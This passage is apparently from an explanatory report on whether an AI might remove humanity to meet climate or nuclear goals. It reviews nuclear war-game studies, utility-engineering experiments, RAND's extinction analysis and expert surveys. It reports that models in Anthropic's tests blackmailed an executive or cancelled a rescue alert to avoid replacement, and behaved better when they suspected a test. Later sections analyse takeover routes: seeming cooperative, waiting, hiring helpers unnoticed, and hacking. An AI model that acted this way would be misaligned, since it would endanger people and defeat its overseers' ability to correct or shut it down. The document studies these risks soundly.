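Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's normal ones, and α and β depend on the quality of the imitation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 the gain is gone. Larger imitations withstood more selection before they failed, which partly supports Barnett's optimism. But the experiment measured the quality of written answers, and a system planning for a whole planet would search through far more than 150 options.

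### Playing out a nuclear crisis

Researchers have watched language models make high-stakes decisions mainly in war games. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in an early set of these games for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, a single model played eight invented countries, choosing each country's actions every turn from a list that ran from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Most models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes.

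The most quoted lines came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world," which is the closest any of these experiments comes to the forecast's wording. But a base model continues text in whatever way seems plausible, and GPT-4-Base's stated reason for another attack was that it had the weapons and so should use them. A system that took the goal of peace literally would have given more consistent reasons. The 2024 models are also long out of date.

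In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in longer simulated crises. He ran 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a hidden value between −95 and 1,000.

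Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical use (%) | Strategic threat (%) | All-out nuclear war (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the situation. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one.

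Payne counts any action with a value of 450 or more as tactical use, and a threat to destroy cities has a value of 850, so some of the 95% may involve a threat but no explosion. Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two came from a rule that simulates accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even an alert, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. At 10% a turn, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions with values of 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes still describe these wars as GPT-5.2's choice. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, focuses on this rule and Payne's interpretation of it.

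The scoring matters even more, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model could give its threats full weight by using one first. In one scenario Payne told each side that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another he mentioned the taboo on nuclear weapons and then said that all options had to be considered. Escalation in such a game is partly good play, and Wiener's war game had the same fault.

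The rules don't fully explain the results. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini, given the same crisis, reached strategic threats within 16 turns. Payne had no human players for comparison, so the study can't show that people would have behaved better under these rules. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, his paper is more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is handing control of missile silos to a chatbot, but that chatbots already help shape the advice human strategists receive.

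*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with a different result. In a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, the AI players avoided war for several turns, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected much worse after reading Rivera and Payne, and they went on to raise the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that we don't know where AI escalation comes from.

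Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the scoring altogether. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios and worked with the data company Scale AI to test eight models on many variations of them. Asking each question five times gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend one of three options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

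Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22%. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, the models advised against it at least 99% of the time. These results are very different from Payne's. The models and the format both differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that many of the explosions in Payne's games came from the contest and its rules. Even a 2% rate is not negligible for a system that makes such decisions repeatedly.

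The answers also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different doctrines. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

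In all these games, a model acted for one country in a dispute with another. Nobody asked it to make nuclear war impossible by any means, so the results are better evidence of how models handle threats than of whether they would remove people to secure peace.

### Putting a price on lives

To test the climate version directly, researchers could ask a model how many human lives it would give up for a given cut in carbon dioxide, then give it tools and see whether it acts on its answer. The best-known experiments on models' values test this less directly.

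Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, asked models thousands of questions of the form "which of these two states of the world would you prefer?" for *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave each outcome x an average utility μ and an uncertainty σ², and chose the values that best predicted the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

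Φ converts the gap into a probability. If the utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should prefer the higher-utility outcome 84% of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern more closely than smaller ones, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

They then worked out exchange rates. For a good X in quantity N, they fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b

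Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Saving one life in the second then has the same utility as saving ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o reportedly showed a ratio of about this size. It appeared to value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of many people.

A model that really held these values and had power would be alarming. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that such results depend heavily on how the question is designed. When they allowed GPT-4o to say that it was indifferent between lives in different countries, it mostly did. A forced choice turns even a very slight leaning into a preference, and the fitted curve then turns that preference into an exchange rate between lives. The curve's logarithm also causes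 problems if it is extended to extinction. The logarithm of 8 billion is only about ten times that of 10, so the formula would treat saving all of humanity as roughly ten times as good as saving ten people. This result comes from the shape of the curve and is no reason to think a model believes it.

Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024) came a little closer to testing the choice between people and the rest of nature. He gave four older models dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid killing someone. Like most people in an earlier survey, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though some differed from human answers in other ways. Choosing between a person and a pet is very different from choosing between people and a rainforest or the atmosphere. Neither experiment measured how models weigh lives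 against tonnes of carbon dioxide, so neither shows what a model in charge of a climate programme would do.

### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a more immediate conflict, between a model and a particular person. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Either the threat of replacement or a clash between the model's assigned goal and the firm's plans could be enough to produce blackmail, which almost disappeared when neither was present.

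In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The system automatically alerts the emergency services, and the model has the authority to cancel the alert. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs, which in the story would have killed him. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the misconduct in these experiments but did not stop it.

Anthropic called the server-room scenario extremely contrived and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use. The researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options and made the compromising facts hard to miss, so a model trained on human stories might well conclude that the plot called for blackmail. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a broader objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts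 to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too quick to describe the animals in human terms.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. This makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as play-acting, because if the model had only been playing a villain in an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. However, what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

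The same result makes the better behavior of later models harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in scenarios like these, but that it also remarked much more often than earlier models that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed internal features linked to that suspicion, misconduct rose somewhat. Some of the improvement was probably real, but a scenario becomes less useful as a test as it becomes well known.

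### From a test to real use

A forced choice shows only which of the listed options a model prefers. To test how much this matters, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and 39% of answers in the other areas. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The order of the options can matter too. Meta's Llama 4 picked the second option 65% of the time in those two-way questions, so a single answer may reflect the order rather than a preference about disarmament.

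Role-play has a different weakness, which is that the experimenter writes the world. It can still establish that a model is capable of a kind of behaviour and that the model's training has not ruled it out. It cannot show how often the behaviour will happen, because that also depends on how often the circumstances arise:

incidents = uses × P(situation) × P(harmful act | situation)

The experiments estimate only how often a model does harm once the situation arises. Suppose people use an agent a billion times, a situation like the email scenario comes up once in 10 million uses, and the model does harm in 5% of those cases. That makes five incidents. Blackmail can therefore be rare in actual use even if the laboratory rate is 96%, but it could still happen.

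### Obedience, judgement or imitation?

The forecast assumes literal obedience, which fits this evidence worst. A machine that obeyed literally would have followed the instruction not to endanger people as faithfully as any other, and would have had no reason to blackmail someone merely because he planned to replace it. If GPT-5.2 had obeyed literally, it would have escalated to win every one of Payne's games, but it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models while writing that it wanted to avoid a nuclear spiral. The models did respond to the scoring and the deadlines, so instructions and incentives clearly matter, but these competed with other tendencies that the models had acquired in training.

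Poor judgement is a bigger factor. Models that give different advice when asked the same question again are not pursuing any fixed aim, good or bad. In Payne's games, Gemini failed to apply its own warning that an opponent's apparent bluffing might hide a real nuclear strike, and predicted restraint on the turn when the strike came.

Imitation probably also plays a part. Payne suggests that the models may treat tactical weapons lightly because Cold War writing described them as usable, and GPT-4-Base's remarks about peace read like satire. None of these experiments can cleanly separate imitation from a goal, since a model that has learned to imitate a character with a goal will often act as that character would. The difference would appear over time, because a system with a fixed goal should return to it after the wording, country or story changes. So far, small changes of that kind have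 been enough to make these models do something else.

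## Could a system carry out such a plan?

Even if a future system consistently pursued one goal, whatever the wording or setting, and removing people scored best on that goal, it would still need the means to remove them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

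The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have refuted this, so they looked for one involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet.

### What RAND found

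The result for nuclear war was the most reassuring. Even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead, Vermeer's team expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, which is cooling caused by smoke that blocks sunlight. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction."

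The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99996%. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone it infected, but people would isolate themselves as the news spread. If one person in 10,000 avoided infection, about 830,000 would survive however deadly the disease was. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to reach isolated communities after society had broken down. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they did not rule it out.

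Ordinary climate change also failed the test, since people could move as far as the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted that this was a true extinction threat and might refute their hypothesis, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever made the gases would have to run a huge chemical industry without international monitors noticing.

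Some of these methods do not suit the forecast's goals. A system told to prevent nuclear war could not use nuclear weapons, and one told to limit global warming would defeat its purpose by heating the planet. Russell's carbon dioxide score is different because it would not directly measure the other gases.

According to the report, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
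- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not discover the plan
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

In the forecast, the objective of removing humans would follow from the goal of reducing climate or nuclear risk. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four requirements. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally. His view that extinction would be very hard to bring about therefore depends partly on how far away he thinks such an AI is.

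### Mass death and extinction

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from two other permanent disasters: a collapse of civilisation that some people survive but that can never be reversed, and a future in which people survive and may even prosper but permanently lose any influence over the future. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation because even an unprecedented global disaster would affect scattered populations differently. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to show why rescue, adaptation and plain survival would all fail.

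RAND set itself a standard so strict that a plan killing 99.99% of people would count as a failure, although it would be by far the worst event in human history.

Such a plan might still satisfy the system in the forecast. At today's average of about 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, 830,000 survivors would emit less than 4 million tonnes a year, less than one large coal-fired power station. They would also struggle to maintain nuclear weapons. A system would have reason to pursue the last survivors only if it cared what their descendants might do centuries later. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore less reassuring than it seems when a system has these goals.

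Any survivors might later die out. The RAND report points out that a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and the review *Extinction of the human species* notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. RAND also acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods, making the shortcomings of each matter less.

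### Laboratories, factories and planning permission

People began to argue publicly about how AI could kill everyone in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it could. In a CNN article republished by Scripps News, Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing a virus, and pointed out that many people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought that a self-improving system might not need a person, because it could use an automated biological laboratory.

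Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a working organism from a design is difficult. He compared it to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the model collapse. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also said that designs for chemical weapons are already public, but the weapons remain rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

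Xing's argument is strongest against the idea that a clever enough program could work everything out in advance. Biology has no equivalent of the Python software that instantly checks a program's output. Experiments take time, use materials and often fail for reasons nobody predicted, so an AI would need many attempts, and each would give people another chance to notice. But in Larsen's example, the AI needs a person who already has access to a laboratory and believes the work has a good purpose, rather than a laboratory of its own. Supply controls would still apply to that person, but might be less effective if the person had a legitimate reason to place the orders.

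Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, makes a more general objection in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. He says that one of the top five scenarios he lists, Bostrom's imagined machine that turns all available matter into paperclips, confuses intelligence with power. He argues that a machine would need planning permission to cover the planet with factories, and that interest groups would go to court and protesters would block the bulldozers.

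Walsh is right that intelligence does not automatically bring power, and this kind of friction does stop many clever people from getting what they want. But it works best against projects that people can see and dislike. The power stations and data centres that an ambitious AI would need look just like the ones companies are already building for profit, and local opposition has delayed some of these without stopping the industry. A system might also gain power slowly, as people handed it more decisions because it made them well.

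### Who decides on a nuclear launch?

The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could include AI in the chain of decisions, AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that air gaps separate nuclear facilities from the public internet and that these facilities meet much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. She gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, which got in on a USB drive. Her example shows that an air gap makes an attack harder, but that a person can still get past it.

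In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Wider agreement has been difficult. The UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command in December 2025, but Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* reports that the two countries declined to sign it.

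After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, China said that AI must remain under human control, and the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. War on the Rocks describes these as confidence-building measures with no means of enforcement or verification. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

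Pravda.Ru reports that no nuclear power has given an AI the authority to launch. That rules out the simplest version of Wiener's push-button war, but a leader with full control of the decision could still be deceived by a false warning. AI may also shape the advice and intelligence that leaders receive, and models in simulated crises have given inconsistent advice. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a related danger, in which an AI interferes with a nuclear command network and the country under attack has minutes to judge whether its rival ordered the interference. The experts it quotes want a military hotline. They also want a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could use the phrase for very different arrangements.

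RAND's finding that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors matters more to the forecast than any of these promises. The promises still matter a great deal beyond the forecast, because an AI could help start a nuclear war without planning to remove humanity.

### What the machines run on

An AI that killed most people today would soon lose the electricity, cooling and supply of new chips it depends on. Large data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and they need constant cooling. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes one dominant provider of advanced AI chips, which relies on another dominant company to manufacture them, in factories that need equipment from other companies.

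Without people, coal and gas power stations would stop when their fuel ran out, and a data centre's backup generators usually have only enough fuel for a day or two. Dams and solar panels could work for longer, but storms would bring down power lines and nobody would repair them. The computers would wear out too. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, about 35% would be left after ten years and 12% after twenty. The real decline would probably be faster, because one broken cooling pump can stop thousands of working chips.

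The RAND team reached the same conclusion about their pathogen scenario. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI could not then find the survivors. People in remote places can live for years without the electricity grid that data centres need.

How much this would deter the system depends on its goal. Russell's system would need working computers throughout its decades of carbon removal. A system told only to prevent nuclear war might accept its own destruction, because if nobody were left to fight, the goal would stay achieved even with every computer switched off. It would still have to keep running until the plan was complete and avoid provoking a nuclear launch before then.

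### Waiting, hiring and hacking

People who take the forecast seriously usually reply that a capable system would see this problem and wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that still depended on human labour could influence leaders and public opinion, pay people or companies to do tasks, or hack critical infrastructure. Like Bostrom's machine, it would have reason to seem cooperative until it could take over.

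An AI's dependence on people can also decline gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how a mostly machine-run industry might grow in space, relying less on people at each stage. The same process could happen in factories on Earth, which matters here because moving to Mars would not help an AI achieve a goal about Earth's atmosphere. Soares worries about robots that can build power stations and factories that make more robots. At some point, he says, people would silently lose the ability to turn the AI off.

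That point looks distant. According to the CNN article, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, Tesla's humanlike robot, and robots do not yet build one another without people. Going from a million capable robots to a billion would take ten doublings, which is ten years if the number doubles every year and fifty if it doubles every five years. The robots would also have to make everything they are made of. An industry that made 99% of its own parts would eventually stop if the missing 1% included chips.

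However, large numbers of robots could do a great deal of harm before they were self-sufficient, while people were still repairing them. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from becoming AI-enabled adversaries.

Waiting has a cost for the system because people may discover it, retrain it or replace it. Let s₁ be the chance that a plan would succeed now and s₂ the chance that it would succeed after T years of automation. If people have a chance d of stopping the system in each year, waiting is better when

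(1 − d)ᵀ × s₂ > s₁

As an invented example, suppose a system's plan has a 1% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in 20 years. If d, the chance each year that the system doesn't last, is 10%, it has a 12% chance of lasting 20 years, so waiting gives it about a 6% chance of success. If d is 30%, waiting gives it only about a 0.04% chance, so it does better to try now. That attempt would still have a 99% chance of failing, and the failure would probably alert everyone.

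Companies now replace their leading models within months, so waiting 20 years would be especially difficult. The system would have to keep a copy running unnoticed or make sure its successors had the same goal. Tests of current models give no evidence that they hold a goal steadily enough to do either.

Hiring people would also risk exposing the plan. If an AI needed 200 helpers and each had a 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, there would be about a 13% chance that none of them did. But helpers can only report what they notice, so this protection depends on whether any of them can tell what the work is for.

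The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, objects to counting deaths at all in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. On this argument, an AI needs only enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could take its time causing extinction, if it wanted to, and could make people do much of the work. The Observatory also thinks RAND had no good reason to assume that a superintelligent system would limit itself to the three threats the study examined.

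The second criticism is fair, and it limits what RAND's study can rule out. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker because Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy buildings and arrest people, whereas an AI would first have to acquire robots or many loyal followers. A system with the forecast's goals would also have less reason to kill people if it controlled the world, because it could then dismantle the warheads and replace the coal plants. The computer in *Colossus* similarly imposes peace while keeping people alive. The Observatory's argument therefore makes permanent disempowerment look easier to reach than extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction would follow.

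Hacking is the ability with the most evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face. An AI skilled at hacking could get money, information and computers to run copies of itself on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a fictional robot insurgency. The participants' priorities included faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared in advance.

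An AI that could break into a system might still be unable to keep it running. An attack that shut down a power grid would also shut down any AI that relied on it, and hacking cannot replace a burnt-out transformer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* raises the possibility that capable AI will come to need far fewer resources. A system that could run on ordinary computers would be much harder to find and switch off, though it would still need electricity and, eventually, new hardware.

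### Means that nobody can describe

Soares considers most of these details irrelevant. He worries about an AI that could start with almost no resources and still build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. He also thinks it could kill people without intending to. If it wanted more computers and had no interest in keeping the planet habitable, it might change the planet until people could no longer live on it. RAND's statement that extinction would have to be intentional does not contradict this, because it covers only the three threats the team studied.

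Khlaaf objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. A claim that a superintelligence will find a method beyond human imagination is very hard to test before it comes true. Xing calls this kind of appeal "handwaving". He accepts it in casual conversation, but wants laws to rest on a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Walsh says his list of scenarios runs from the vaguest and least probable to the most precise and most probable, and it starts with the one in which we'll never know how it happened.

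Soares's position has some merit, since a beginner can confidently predict that AlphaZero will beat them without being able to predict its moves. But that confidence comes from a long record of games, and both players start with the same pieces. An AI that set out to defeat humanity would have no such record, and it would start out running on hardware that its opponents own and maintain.

The intermediate steps are easier to test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to become much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress on each of these. They can also watch for machines that run a power station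 or a chip factory for a year without human help, since an AI would need such machines before it could do without people.

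## How likely do experts and forecasters think it is?

No major survey has included a question on how likely a self-trained AI is to become general and then remove people to reduce climate or nuclear risk. The best-known surveys cover human extinction, or something about as bad and as permanent, from AI of any kind. This scenario is one way that could happen, so the survey figures are at most a ceiling on its probability. Someone who gives the broad outcome a 10% chance can't consistently give this scenario more than 10% over the same period.

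### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly severe and lasting way. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that question, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

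Other participants in 2023 saw a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than for the broader question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in their journal article on the survey that 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

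AI Impacts collected answers for its next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The median doubled in a year, but medians jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred researchers had answered slightly lower, the median would have been below 10%.

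The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group had 1,580 respondents. They answered a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

The survey question closest to the forecast was about worries for the next 30 years. About 46% of the researchers thought powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes false information easier to spread. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about deepfakes because they already exist.

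Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies that people have underrated the method because they misunderstood it, and that her team's overly brief description may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

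The wording of the question can change the answers a lot, though. In the 2024 round, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier survey by Grace's team.

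Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the discussion, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

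Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small survey about self-improving AI, a subject closer to the forecast's opening steps. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. But a major risk could fall far short of extinction, and the question didn't specify the system's goal.

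*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts survey's question about existential risk to 241 language models. Their median answer matches that of the researchers surveyed, but it is hardly independent evidence, since the models were trained on text that includes the published polls.

### Forecasters with a track record

Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, therefore ran a tournament in 2022 that brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about politics and economics. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median answers about AI:

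| Event before 2100 | AI experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12 | 2.1 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3 | 0.38 |

The experts thought extinction was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But both groups thought a catastrophe with many survivors was several times more likely than extinction, which fits the RAND team's finding that killing everyone would be very hard.

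The participants argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive explanations, and hardly changed each other's minds. In a follow-up by the institute, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the subject for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI could become that dangerous.

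Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI than on politics. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters' extinction figure less, but someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about extinction. The institute found no clear connection between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term fears.

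The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* discuss a mistake in how the institute first presented one result. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. It reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that description would expect it to lose the vote. The institute corrected its report.

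In spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in a Greek version by Insider.gr, calls these polls the best available attempt to estimate the risk. It concludes that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds are worryingly high.

Some alarming figures are for events much smaller than the removal of humans. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses without any deaths.

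### What individuals said in 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who wrote about mesa-optimisers in 2019, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, the year's most quoted estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) traces such fears to a loss of control as AI does more on its own. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low. His figure is for future systems without proper safeguards.

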